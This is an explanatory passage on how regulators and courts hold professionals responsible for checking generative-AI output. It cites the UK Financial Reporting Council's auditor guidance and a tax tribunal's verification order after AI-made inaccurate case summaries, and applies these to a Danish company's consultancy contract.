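The UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance for auditors on generative AI in March 2026. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) calls the council the first audit regulator to do so, and reports that auditors remain responsible for their judgements whatever technology they use. The guidance lists uncritical acceptance of AI output as a risk. The council's chief executive told City AM that its job is to regulate the people accountable for algorithms, not the algorithms themselves (*AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*).

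These duties give professionals a strong reason to check, but mostly leave the method to them. A signature shows who is responsible for an error, but is little evidence that the signatory could have found it. One British tax tribunal went further in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026), after AI had produced inaccurate case summaries. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom*, the tribunal ordered the party to attach the full judgments, quote from them directly and declare that each statement of fact, case summary and reference had been checked. These requirements also make errors easier for the other side to find.

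Management consultants generally have no such regulator, so a consultancy's duty to check depends mainly on its contract. The Danish company could adopt the tribunal's terms and ask for copies of the sources behind the six main claims, with the name of the person who checked each one.
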